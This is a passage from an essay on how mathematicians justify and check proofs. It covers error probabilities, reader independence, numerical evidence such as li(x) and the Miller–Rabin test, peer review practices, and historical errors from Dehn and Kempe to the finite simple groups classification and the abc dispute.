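### Justified and wrong

Silvia De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, starts from the fact that careful mathematicians make mistakes. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a serious gap was found a few months later, and he and Richard Taylor needed a year of intense work to repair it. In 1910, Max Dehn published an argument for a lemma (a theorem whose main use is in proving others) about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces, and mathematicians used the lemma to prove many other results. Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in Dehn's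 argument in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos first proved the lemma in 1957.

De Toffoli thinks it is too strict to say that only a genuine proof can justify belief in a theorem. By that standard, Dehn was never justified, even though he did everything the profession could reasonably ask. On her account, mathematicians need a simil-proof, which may turn out to contain a fatal error. They must be able to share it with trained colleagues and answer challenges to it, and they must be willing to give up a step they cannot defend. The main purpose of this kind of justification is to let the community correct the mistakes its members will inevitably make.

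De Toffoli imagines a mathematician called Gianna, whose mathematical hunches are nearly always true but who can give no arguments for them. Even if Gianna is right more often than anybody else, nobody can examine the process behind the hunches to find or fix its errors. De Toffoli therefore denies that Gianna's beliefs are mathematically justified, although other people might reasonably rely on hunches with such a good record.

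The example shows that being reliable and being open to correction are different things. Checking can also be open to correction without being reliable. Dehn's argument was in print for nineteen years before Kneser found the gap. So agreement is good evidence only if people are fairly likely to find errors, as well as able to correct them.

### A thousand steps

Avigad explains why one might doubt that checkers' judgments about proofs are reliable. A formal proof with a single wrong step is not a proof, and even a simple result in number theory can require thousands of steps from the axioms of set theory. In Avigad's example, a checker has a 1% chance of misjudging each step. If the errors are independent, the chance of judging every step correctly is about 37% for 100 steps and less than 2% for 400. An informal proof gives the checker even less information, and it usually relies on earlier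 papers that could contain errors.

Yet mathematicians do get long proofs right. Avigad argues that this calculation is misleading because it treats a proof as a chain of equally fragile links. Real proofs are modular, made of lemmas that readers can check separately. If somebody found a mistake in Euclid's proof that every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor, they could replace that proof and keep the rest of the argument that there are infinitely many primes. A paper can contain a misstated lemma and still establish its main result, provided that the repair is minor. The figure of 0.37 is the probability that no step is wrong, and the theorem may be much more likely than that to be true.

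There may also be several ways to prove the same lemma. If a mathematician can think of three, each with an independent 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is only 1 in 64.

Readers also test claims on special cases. Suppose an argument about groups (systems with one operation, such as combining rotations) uses the rule (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ. An expert who knows that ab and ba differ in some groups can try the rule on the smallest such group, which has six elements, and find that it fails. The error is easy to miss because the rule holds for ordinary multiplication. Mathematicians make these tests more powerful by stating their lemmas as generally as they can, because the more a lemma claims, the easier it is to find a counterexample if it is false.

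Avigad recalls a talk in which Jon Borwein showed a computer's negative answer to a long sum that had no negative terms. Borwein counted this in the software's favour because people tend to accept a wrong answer that looks right, and nobody would accept this one.

Suppose checks like these catch nine out of ten of the errors that would otherwise get through. The chance of an error at each step then falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the probability that all 1,000 steps are right rises from 0.37 to about 0.90.

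### Several readers

Other people can catch some of the errors that remain. Suppose that three readers each have a 70% chance of noticing a particular error. If they work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they share a blind spot, so that whatever one misses the others miss too, the chance is 30%, the same as with one reader.

We can use the same figures to estimate how strong the evidence from readers' agreement is. Suppose half of all new proofs contain a serious error and readers never object to a sound proof. After three independent readers approve a proof, the chance that it contains a serious error falls from 50% to about 2.6%. If the readers all miss the same errors, it falls only to about 23%. Agreement is evidence in both cases because readers are more likely to approve a sound proof than an unsound one, but it is much stronger evidence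 when the readers are independent.

Even a small shared blind spot makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose three readers each catch 70% of errors, but one error in ten is of a kind that none of them can see. If they are independent on the rest, the chance that all three miss an error is about 11%, four times what it would be if they were fully independent. Adding more readers with the same training cannot bring it below 10%.

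Line Edslev Andersen and two colleagues have argued that the strength of acceptance as evidence depends on how many mathematicians have checked a proof, not on who they are. De Toffoli agrees that repeated checks make an error less likely, but calls it "far-fetched" to assume that the checks are independent in practice, so it matters who did them. Mathematicians who accept a result because they trust a colleague should not count at all, since they have not checked the proof. The arithmetic supports De Toffoli's view. It also gives a reason to apply Longino's conditions in mathematics, because a community that ignores critics from outside its inner circle may be losing readers who would notice errors that its members miss.

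### Six conditions for reliable checking

Agreement about a proof is good evidence that it is correct if people would probably not have agreed on a faulty one. Six conditions help make agreement on a faulty proof unlikely, and Euclid's proof meets all of them.

1. Readers share their starting points. Some mathematicians used to count 1 as a prime. Anyone who does so has to reject Euclid's proof at gap (d), because 1 divides 1, while a colleague who does not will accept it. Neither has reasoned badly, and their disagreement is no evidence of a mistake in the argument.
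2. They can check the steps one by one. A reader who doubts gap (c) can leave the rest of the proof alone and do one line of algebra: if two numbers are p × a and p × b, their difference is p × (a − b). When an argument persuades people only as a whole, those who disagree about it may never find out where they part company.
3. The argument is transferable, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's term for an argument whose text alone can convince an expert, without any need to trust the author. A reader who thought Euclid a fraud could check his proof as well as an admirer could. If Gianna simply announced that the primes never run out, her colleagues could only ask how often she had been right before.
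4. A single counterexample refutes a general claim. People sometimes think Euclid showed that n, one more than the product of the listed primes, is always prime. If we start with the list 2 and add the next prime each time, the first five values are 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, which are all prime. The sixth is 30,031, and a student who multiplies 59 by 509 can settle the matter, whatever the professor thinks.
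5. The checkers are at least partly independent. If everybody learned from the same textbook that n is always prime, they could go on reassuring each other for years. People with different habits notice different things. Mathematicians whose whole numbers start at 1 have no reason to worry about a 0 on Euclid's list, but anyone who writes the proof in Lean has to rule it out.
6. Other people reuse the result in ways that would expose an error. Somebody who believed that n is always prime might use it to produce large primes. They would soon be working with 30,031, and their results would start to go wrong even if they had never read the faulty proof.

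Reuse is a better test of theorems than of proofs. Dehn's lemma was true, so using it could not lead to a contradiction, however bad his argument was. Nineteen years of use gave mathematicians some reason to believe the lemma, but very little reason to think that Dehn had proved it. Somebody had to examine the argument to find out whether he had.

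## Whether mathematics really does without experiment

Mathematicians used Dehn's lemma for nineteen years without running into trouble, which was evidence for it but not proof. They routinely use such evidence when they compute thousands of cases, trust patterns that have held so far, and sometimes choose axioms because of what follows from them. This looks much like experiment, so the claim that mathematics does without experiment needs some care.

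### Counting primes

The function π(x) counts the primes up to x, so π(10) is 4. As a boy, Gauss noticed that primes near x have a density of about 1/log(x), where log is the natural logarithm. Near a million, for example, about one number in 14 is prime. Integrating this density (in effect, adding it up) as far as x gives an estimate of π(x) called the logarithmic integral, or li(x).

The estimate is very accurate. Granville and Martin report in *Prime Number Races* that there are 5,761,455 primes up to 10⁸, and that the estimate is about 750 too high. At 10²² it is about 1.9 billion too high, an error of one part in 100 billion.

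In 1914 the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) overtakes li(x), and falls behind again, infinitely often. Yet li(x) is larger than π(x) in every case that anyone has computed. Gauss checked this up to three million. Chao and Plymen (2010) write in *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* that by 1914 the numerical evidence that li(x) is always larger was overwhelming. Büthe (2015) showed in *An analytic method for bounding ψ(x)* that it is larger for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹.

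Littlewood's proof gave no indication of where this first happens. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed that it happens below 10 to the power 10 to the power 10 to the power 34, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about primes. Revers (2025), in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)*, traces how later mathematicians lowered this figure. R. S. Lehman found a reversal near 10¹¹⁶⁵ in 1966, and in 2000 Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found one near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, still the lowest known. Revers lists 13 places where an earlier reversal might occur and thinks they would be very difficult to rule out.

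Nobody can count the primes up to 10³¹⁶. Lehman's method instead takes a weighted average of the difference π(x) − li(x), suitably scaled, over a short interval. The weights are all positive, so if the average is positive, the difference is positive somewhere in the interval. Mathematicians can calculate the average with a strict limit on the error, using the zeros of a function that Bernhard Riemann connected with the primes. Chao and Plymen used two million of these zeros. The method shows that a reversal exists without identifying one. When *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) appeared, nobody could name a single x for which π(x) is larger than li(x), even though Chao and Plymen had proved that this holds for at least 10¹⁵⁴ consecutive integers.

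Mathematicians do not object to computers or numerical work as such. Büthe's result took about 1,200 hours of computing, and it is a theorem because his error bounds cover every x in the range, including those nobody looked at individually. But mathematicians refuse to infer that a pattern continues beyond the cases they have covered.

The example shows one reason for refusing to accept computed cases as proof. There are infinitely many whole numbers, and every case anyone has computed lies at the small end. Littlewood showed that π(x) exceeds li(x) infinitely often, by at least a constant times √x · log log log x / log x. The triple logarithm grows without limit, but it rises only from about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ to about 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. Checking a million more cases will not reveal a break in a pattern if the break depends on a term that grows this slowly.

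The cases were still a good guide to what would happen at some new x. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that π(x) is less than li(x) about 99.99997% of the time, if each x has a weight of 1/x. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function.

Riemann's work also explains the pattern. It implies that li(x) estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, plus some smaller terms, so it tends to be too high as an estimate of the primes alone. When Granville and Martin subtract a correction for the squares, the errors go both ways. The estimate is 131 too high at 10⁸ and 15 too low at 10⁹. Someone who knew this would have expected li(x) to be larger as a rule, but would also have wondered whether the fluctuations might sometimes outweigh the correction. The cases were good evidence that li(x) is usually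 too high, but poor evidence that it always is.

### Twenty rounds of a primality test

Evidence from cases is much stronger when people can pick the cases at random and know how often a false claim would fail in a given case. The Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime, meets both conditions.

The test relies on a fact about primes. If n is an odd prime and b is any smaller positive whole number, then raising b to the power (n − 1)/2 and dividing by n leaves a remainder of either 1 or n − 1. Take 30,031, the number from Euclid's argument. If we raise 2 to the power 15,015 and divide by 30,031, the remainder is 13,635. So 30,031 is not prime, and we have found this out without finding 59 or 509. The number 2 is a "witness" that 30,031 is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors. (For numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the test also looks at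 some lower powers.)

A witness is a number below n that proves n is composite, so a prime has none. Hamami explains in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* that if n is composite, more than three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses. A computer can therefore pick numbers below n at random and check whether each is a witness. If it finds one, n is certainly composite. If n is composite, the chance that twenty picks include no witness is less than 4⁻²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

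The chance that a number that passes the test is composite also depends on how common primes are. Only about one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime. Even so, if we pick a 300-digit number at random and it passes twenty rounds, the chance that it is composite is below one in a billion.

Long published proofs are much less reliable than this. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, say that minor and major mistakes are common in the mathematical literature. Jonathan Borwein and David Bailey, who advocated computer experiments in mathematics, compared computed results with Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They guessed that only 50 or 100 people could digest the proof, and argued that if there is even a 1% chance that all of them missed the same subtle error, many computed results are more secure.

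The philosopher Don Fallis argues that mathematicians therefore have no good grounds for refusing evidence like the Miller–Rabin test. They may be more cautious than other scientists, but caution does not explain the refusal, because they accept some deductive methods that are less reliable. One is trial division, in which someone shows that n is prime by trying every possible factor and may make a mistake at any point. People who cared only about avoiding error would sometimes prefer Miller–Rabin. Fallis considers several other advantages, relevant to knowledge, that deductive proofs might have over probabilistic ones, and rejects them all.

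Easwaran's answer is transferability, meaning that a proof can convince readers without their having to trust its author. Suppose a paper lists twenty numbers and shows that none of them is a witness against n. Readers can check the calculations, but they have to trust that the author picked the numbers at random and didn't search for twenty that would pass. This is a good reason for journals to insist on proofs, but a weaker reason for an individual to doubt that n is prime, since any reader with a computer can run the test again with fresh random numbers and get excellent evidence that doesn't depend on the paper.

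Hamami accepts that neither method is always more reliable. A proof becomes more reliable as more people check it, and the test becomes more reliable with more rounds, so either can overtake the other. The difference he sees is in what happens over time. If a proof contains mistakes that can be repaired, competent mathematicians will find and repair them after a finite number of attempts, and they will then have a correct proof, which guarantees the theorem. More rounds of the test only make an error less likely. They never give a guarantee unless the computer tries so many numbers that the test turns into a deduction. (Just over a quarter of the numbers below n would be enough, which is out of the question when n has 300 digits.)

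This reply is less decisive than it looks. Hamami counts mathematicians as competent only if they would get the checking right after finitely many tries, so the guarantee nearly follows from his definition. He also concedes that they may never know for certain when they have removed the last mistake. Self-correction isn't unique to proofs either, since a composite number that passed twenty rounds would very probably fail the twenty-first. But the arguments themselves still differ, because a run of successful rounds leaves open the possibility that n is composite, which a correct proof rules out.

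Alexander Paseau argues that people can nevertheless know a mathematical statement from inductive evidence alone. The Miller–Rabin test is extraordinarily reliable even by the standards of the exact sciences, and we accept that physicists have knowledge. This seems right for primality, but it does not follow that Gauss's data could have given anyone similar knowledge about li(x), even if the pattern had been true. There is a theorem about how often the Miller–Rabin test catches a composite number, whereas nobody in 1914 could say how likely a false pattern was to hold for the first three million cases.

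Paseau's conclusion is also compatible with the mathematicians' refusal, because knowing something is different from certifying it. Neither he nor Fallis asks mathematicians to change their standard, but Borwein wanted inductive methods fully admitted into mathematical argument.

### Proof in the role of experiment

Another possibility is that proof is itself mathematics' equivalent of experiment. Jaffe and Quinn argued in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993) that proof does for mathematics what laboratory work does for physics. It catches wrong speculations, and people looking for a proof often find unexpected facts.

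Jaffe and Quinn had a practical worry about physicists working on string theory, above all Edward Witten, who were producing striking mathematical claims without proofs. These physicists could not test their ideas by experiment, so mathematicians had in effect become their experimenters. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed the speculation but wanted authors to label it, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". They also wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof. They feared that without such rules, readers would not know what they could rely on, and few people would bother to prove a result that someone else had already claimed. Jaffe had experienced something similar. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory, on which Jaffe and two colleagues had been working. After two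 years without any sign of a proof, the three resumed work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

Many of the published replies to Jaffe and Quinn were about freedom and credit. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Atiyah thought their proposals would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He recalled that W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his main theorem on harmonic forms was essentially faulty, and that Hodge kept the glory after better analysts had corrected it. In his response, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston complained that Jaffe and Quinn had reduced mathematics to a single scale from speculation to rigour. The historian Jeremy Gray pointed out that labels do not help when both author and referee mistakenly believe that a result is proved.

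In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn said that they wanted speculation labelled as such, not suppressed. They added that a few exceptional mathematicians can judge new work for themselves, but everyone else has to rely on the literature.

Some of the replies discussed the comparison with experiment. Mac Lane called it "clearly faulty", because experiments depend on instruments, may not be final and can even be fudged, while the proof that there are infinitely many primes "is always there". Armand Borel regarded the study of special cases as the experimental side of mathematics and the search for general theorems as its theoretical side, and he expected proofs in both. James Glimm observed that science has a further standard, since a scientific conclusion needs correct hypotheses as well as correct reasoning.

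Mac Lane's contrast makes mathematics look more secure than it is. Euclid's proof may always be there, but Dehn's also seemed sound until Kneser examined it. Glimm's point marks a deeper difference, which is that an experiment can contradict a physicist whose reasoning is perfect because it adds information that was not in the hypotheses, while a proof only shows what the hypotheses already imply. Jaffe and Quinn are right that proof keeps speculation in check, but it does so by giving critics an argument to examine rather than a new observation.

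### Choosing axioms

Mathematicians cannot decide which axioms to start from just by checking proofs. The axiom of choice, for example, states that for any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick one member from each, even if nobody can give a rule for doing so. Ernst Zermelo relied on it in 1904, and when critics objected, he defended it partly by listing results mathematicians wanted but could not prove without it. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together again to make two balls, each as large as the first. Some people treat this as a surprising fact about extremely complicated pieces and others as a reason to distrust the axiom, even though both sides can agree about every line of the proof.

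Gödel thought that consequences could count in an axiom's favour. In a 1947 essay he imagined axioms that are not self-evident but have so many verifiable consequences, and help to solve so many problems, that mathematicians would have to accept them much as physicists accept a well-established theory. He called a consequence verifiable if mathematicians can also prove it without the new axiom, though with more difficulty. In his reply to Jaffe and Quinn, Gregory Chaitin likewise urged number theorists to adopt useful new axioms, as physicists had adopted Schrödinger's equation.

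Gödel's essay was about the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. He and Cohen showed between them that ZFC, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. An additional axiom could settle the question. One candidate, the axiom of constructibility, limits sets to those that can be built in stages by explicit definitions. It implies the continuum hypothesis, but most set theorists reject the axiom.

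In *Naturalism in Mathematics* (1997), the philosopher Penelope Maddy argues that set theorists judge axioms by how well they serve the goals of set theory. They want a single theory in which all of mathematics can be carried out, and they want it to restrict what exists as little as possible. Constructibility is too restrictive for these goals. Maddy regards this as a good mathematical reason for rejecting it, one that needs no philosophical theory behind it.

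Her account fits what set theorists do, but it helps little when people have different goals. Mathematicians weigh an axiom's consequences against other mathematics they already believe or would like to have. These consequences are not observations that everyone has to accept, and someone who prefers a sparser universe of sets has made no mistake in reasoning.

A contradiction is the one consequence of a set of axioms that almost nobody would accept. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced a proof that the standard axioms for the whole numbers contradict each other. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk soon found a flaw in his outline, and Nelson withdrew the claim. Klowden and Tao use the episode to show how well mathematicians can settle even a claim far outside the mainstream, and they credit the nearly universal acceptance of the same foundations. Mathematicians' agreement on those foundations comes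 only partly from checking proofs. Disagreement about axioms causes limited trouble, though, because people can state which ones they have used. Somebody who rejects the axiom of choice can still accept that Banach and Tarski's result follows from it.

### Searching and certifying

Experiment plays a large part in finding results. A computer program called PSLQ takes several numbers, written out to many decimal places, and looks for whole-number multiples of them that add up to zero. People used it to discover this formula:

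π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × (4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6))

Here π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first three terms already give 3.14159. Each further matching decimal place made a coincidence less likely, but mathematicians counted the formula as established only when they had a proof, which Hamami reproduces in a few lines.

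Mathematicians also make predictions and test them. For most values of x, more primes up to x leave a remainder of 3 than a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Bays and Hudson used approximate calculations to predict that the order would switch near 1.4898 × 10¹². Granville and Martin report that a search found the switch at 1,488,478,427,089.

"Without experiment" is therefore a rule about certification. Mathematicians may use evidence from cases to decide what to believe and where to look, but not to call a statement a theorem. The rule is stricter than reliability alone can justify, as the Miller–Rabin test shows. Its advantage is that mathematicians don't have to argue about how many cases are enough. They usually have no way to answer that question, and the evidence about li(x) would have led them to answer it wrongly.

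Mathematicians may still build on statements they have not proved, provided they say so. Skewes openly assumed the Riemann hypothesis in deriving his 1933 bound. In 1955 he published a far larger bound that did not rely on that assumption.

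## What referees and readers check

Since only a proof can turn a conjecture into a theorem, it matters a great deal who checks the proof and how closely. For most new work, the first outsider with a duty to look for mistakes is a referee, an expert whom a journal's editor asks for an anonymous report. Referees in laboratory sciences have to trust that the equipment worked as described. A mathematics paper contains the argument itself, so a referee could in principle work through every step, though few do.

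### One referee and a day or two

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers. The study also drew on 100 technical reports on whether proofs were correct and 120 "quick opinions" on whether results were important. Most of the journals were highly ranked, so practice elsewhere may be laxer.

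Leading journals often ask senior mathematicians for quick opinions first, then ask somebody younger to check the proofs. Editors usually want only one technical report, because checking takes so long that a second seems wasteful. The interviewees spent about eight to ten hours on an average paper, compared with two to six hours in other disciplines, and one had done nothing else for about six weeks. Granville needed weeks for a 104-page paper in a familiar field, and did not check every detail. A panel of referees spent years on Hales's sphere-packing proof and still could not vouch for all of it.

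Editors also disagree about how much of a proof-based paper referees should check. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) wrote to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Six editors thought a referee should check every proof in detail, though one of them admitted to being happy with a referee who checked some. Five others thought checking some proofs was enough. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The figure was 61% at top journals and 43% at middling ones, though with so few replies these are only impressions.

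All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author mainly responsible for mistakes. One put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at 85%.

### How referees choose what to read closely

Referees usually look first for the main structure of the argument. An expert who has worked on a problem knows where the difficulty must lie, so one interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37. They give much less attention to steps that standard methods could handle. Another referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent, and simply believed the second part.

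Referees slow down when something looks wrong, such as a theorem that seems too strong for the author's methods, a lemma that clashes with what they believe about the area, or a passage that suddenly becomes vague. Andersen, who interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing, also found that they compare results with what they already know and mostly save detailed checking for the ones that surprise them.

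This is a sensible way to spend ten hours. It can expose a false theorem before anyone has found the faulty step in its proof, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake in a routine-looking step that leads to a believable conclusion.

The author's record matters too, since referees normally know who wrote the paper. They give careful authors the benefit of the doubt, but less so when those authors write outside their speciality. An editor in the survey by Geist and colleagues wrote that sometimes almost nothing needs checking, for example when the author is well known. Easwaran's ideal of transferability, on which the text alone convinces an expert, therefore describes what a proof makes possible better than what referees do. One of Greiffenhagen's editors thought the hardest cases were technical papers by very good mathematicians, in which everybody believes the theorem but the proof is subtly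 wrong.

Hiding authors' names from referees might help. The American Mathematical Society tried this in the 1970s, met passionate objections and dropped it, then introduced it at two journals in 2022. Granville opposes the practice because he thinks referees explain mistakes less helpfully when they do not know that the author is a beginner. Experts can also recognise good work by someone without a reputation. In 2013 they hesitated over a difficult manuscript about gaps between primes by Yitang Zhang, who was then unknown, but once they began reading they quickly recognised a major advance.

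Referees rarely find an error that ruins a paper. More often they find a gap, a place where they cannot see how one line leads to the next. Authors can usually fill it by writing more, and sometimes a referee realises on a second reading that the step was easy. Nick Katz, one of the referees of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailed Wiles a series of questions. Wiles could answer them until one exposed a gap that took a year to repair. Katz had already heard Wiles lecture on the argument and had missed the problem.

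Occasionally a referee remains unconvinced by a proof that its author still believes, and neither can point to a clear mistake. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned only at a party that people in the field doubted the result but had not yet found an error.

Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree. They used data from one mathematics conference and seven conferences in theoretical computer science, a field whose main results are also theorems, because journals that use a single referee cannot provide such data. They sorted recommendations into accept, borderline and reject, and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two referees agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for the mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for the computer science conferences. It averaged 0.13 for two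 neuroscience journals and two information science conferences.

These figures fit the idea that people agree unusually easily about proofs, but they are weak evidence that anybody checked the proofs. The referees were also judging whether papers were interesting, and computer science conferences accept reports from referees who say they did not check the details.

### Citing results on trust

Mathematicians use many theorems whose proofs they have not checked. Geist and colleagues quote Hales on Frederick Almgren's 1,728-page proof of a fundamental theorem about surfaces of least area. Hales would have felt lucky to get through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were reason enough to cite it.

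Aiso Heinze asked 40 German mathematicians when they accept a theorem in their daily work. On average, they said they frequently accept one if the proof appeared long ago and nobody has found a contradiction since. Professors relied on journals and on the community less often than doctoral students and postdocs did.

In a larger study, *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, Dreher and Heinze (2018) surveyed 243 mathematicians from around the world who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious German research institute. They rated reasons for accepting a theorem on a scale from 1 to 6, and agreed most strongly with having checked the proof step by step themselves. Three other reasons got middling support: having checked the main ideas or some examples, knowing that enough other mathematicians had checked the proof, and seeing it in a refereed journal, which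 was rated lowest.

The averages combine three groups. A minority rejected every reason except their own complete check. The other two groups were about equally large. One trusted its own partial checks more than journals, and the other trusted journals more. Postdocs trusted journals more than full professors did, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. People who had never refereed a paper trusted journals more than experienced referees did, by a full standard deviation, which suggests that refereeing lowers people's trust in the process. But only seven participants had never refereed. All the answers were self-reports, and mathematicians may believe they check more than they do.

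In an earlier survey of 118 American mathematicians, however, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber found that 72% agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it. Dreher and Heinze point out that more than half of that sample had never refereed for a journal.

Trusting cited theorems can add up to a considerable risk. If a proof uses twenty of them, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 18%. The cited papers have citations of their own. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees was listening to a doctoral student explain a finished thesis when it became clear that the result could not be true. The student's calculations were correct but relied on a published paper that contained an error.

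Faulty proofs pose less risk than their number might suggest, because a mathematician who cites a theorem needs only the theorem to be true. Dehn's lemma, for example, was true even though Dehn's proof of it was faulty.

### Kempe's swaps and Voevodsky's lemma

Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years. He imagined a map coloured with four colours except for one blank country with five neighbours. If the neighbours use all four colours, one colour, say blue, appears twice. Kempe wanted to recolour both blue neighbours so that the blank country could be blue.

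Kempe started from one blue neighbour and swapped blue and green in it and in every country he could reach from it through blue and green countries alone. Countries that share a border still have different colours after such a swap. He then did the same from the other blue neighbour, using blue and yellow. Each swap works by itself, but the first can create a path of blue and yellow countries that makes the second turn another neighbour blue. In 1890 Heawood produced a map of 25 countries where this happens.

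Heawood's map was a counterexample to Kempe's method but not to the theorem, since four colours are enough for that map too. No amount of successful map colouring would have exposed the mistake. Heawood also used Kempe's swaps to prove that five colours are enough for any map. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer's help.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his mistakes in his 2014 essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. One was in a paper from the early 1990s on the cohomology of algebraic varieties. From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the mistake. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key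 lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He found a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

Voevodsky thought the mistake had lasted because mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Greiffenhagen's interviewees describe the same habits among referees.

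Around 1990, Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about higher-dimensional algebraic structures that turned out to be false. Carlos Simpson offered a counterexample in 1998 but could not say which step of their proof had failed, so it was unclear who was wrong. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013. Other mathematicians doubted it and avoided using it, but nobody pressed Voevodsky and Kapranov to settle the matter. Voevodsky became a leading advocate of proof assistants.

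### A proof that nobody has read

The classification of finite simple groups is a much harder test of communal checking. Finite groups (such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same) are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

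More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021), a philosophical study that draws on Alma Steingart's history of the project, gives its length as 300 to 500 papers and as many as 15,000 pages. Nobody has read it all. Paul Fong, reviewing one 260-page instalment, admitted that he had not read or followed all the details. Daniel Gorenstein, whose 16-step plan guided the later work, made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and later added that the referee could not follow it either.

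Group theorists knew that the papers contained mistakes, but they expected all of them to be "local", meaning that experts could repair them with known methods. They were also confident that they had not missed a group, because so many people had approached the problem from different directions that somebody would have found it. John Thompson, one of the leading contributors, was less sure of his own ability to find one. When a colleague asked him to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found a missing group, Thompson said he would have no chance.

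The group theorists' confidence is an example of what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls coverage-supported belief. People can reasonably believe that no war has broken out because they would have heard about it. Such a belief depends on good coverage, which means that somebody is looking, is likely to notice and would spread the news. The coverage was not good enough around 1980. Gorenstein said the proof was completed in February 1981, but the part about "quasithin" groups was missing, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed more than a thousand pages to supply it in 2004.

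Gorenstein and others had also begun to write a shorter, more orderly version of the proof, partly because they feared that the knowledge needed to repair the old one would be lost when its authors died. Eight of an expected eleven volumes had appeared by 2021.

In October 2026, the company Axiom announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its AI agents had produced a complete machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that they found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps, and used a different argument. The theorem is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) traces the faulty argument to a 1986 paper by Walter, who was already notorious for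 local errors, and reports that the repair needed a new theorem. The mistake had lasted for forty years. The group theorists were right about the list of groups but perhaps too optimistic about how local the mistakes were.

### The abc dispute

Checking has been less successful with a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but there are exceptions. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. The conjecture is that if the product is raised to any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds the result in only finitely many sums.

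In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a series of papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture with an elaborate theory of his own, but few people could follow them. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the argument with Mochizuki in Kyoto, then wrote that an essential step did not follow. Mochizuki answered that they had oversimplified his theory by treating objects as the same when the theory distinguishes them. In 2021 a refereed journal published the papers. Mochizuki was its chief editor, although other editors handled the submission.

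Publication did not end the disagreement. Greiffenhagen reported in 2023 that some mathematicians thought the proof correct, others thought it flawed, and many suspended judgement. The dispute resembles the standoffs between authors and referees, except that it is public. A counterexample to the conjecture could show that the proof fails, but nobody has found one, and none exists if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians usually resolve a gap by explaining the argument further, but years of explanation left the main critics unconvinced.

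Such cases are rare, but they show why certification needs more than a journal's approval. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its million-dollar prizes allow for this by requiring that a solution appear in a refereed journal, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it.

### How far to trust the literature

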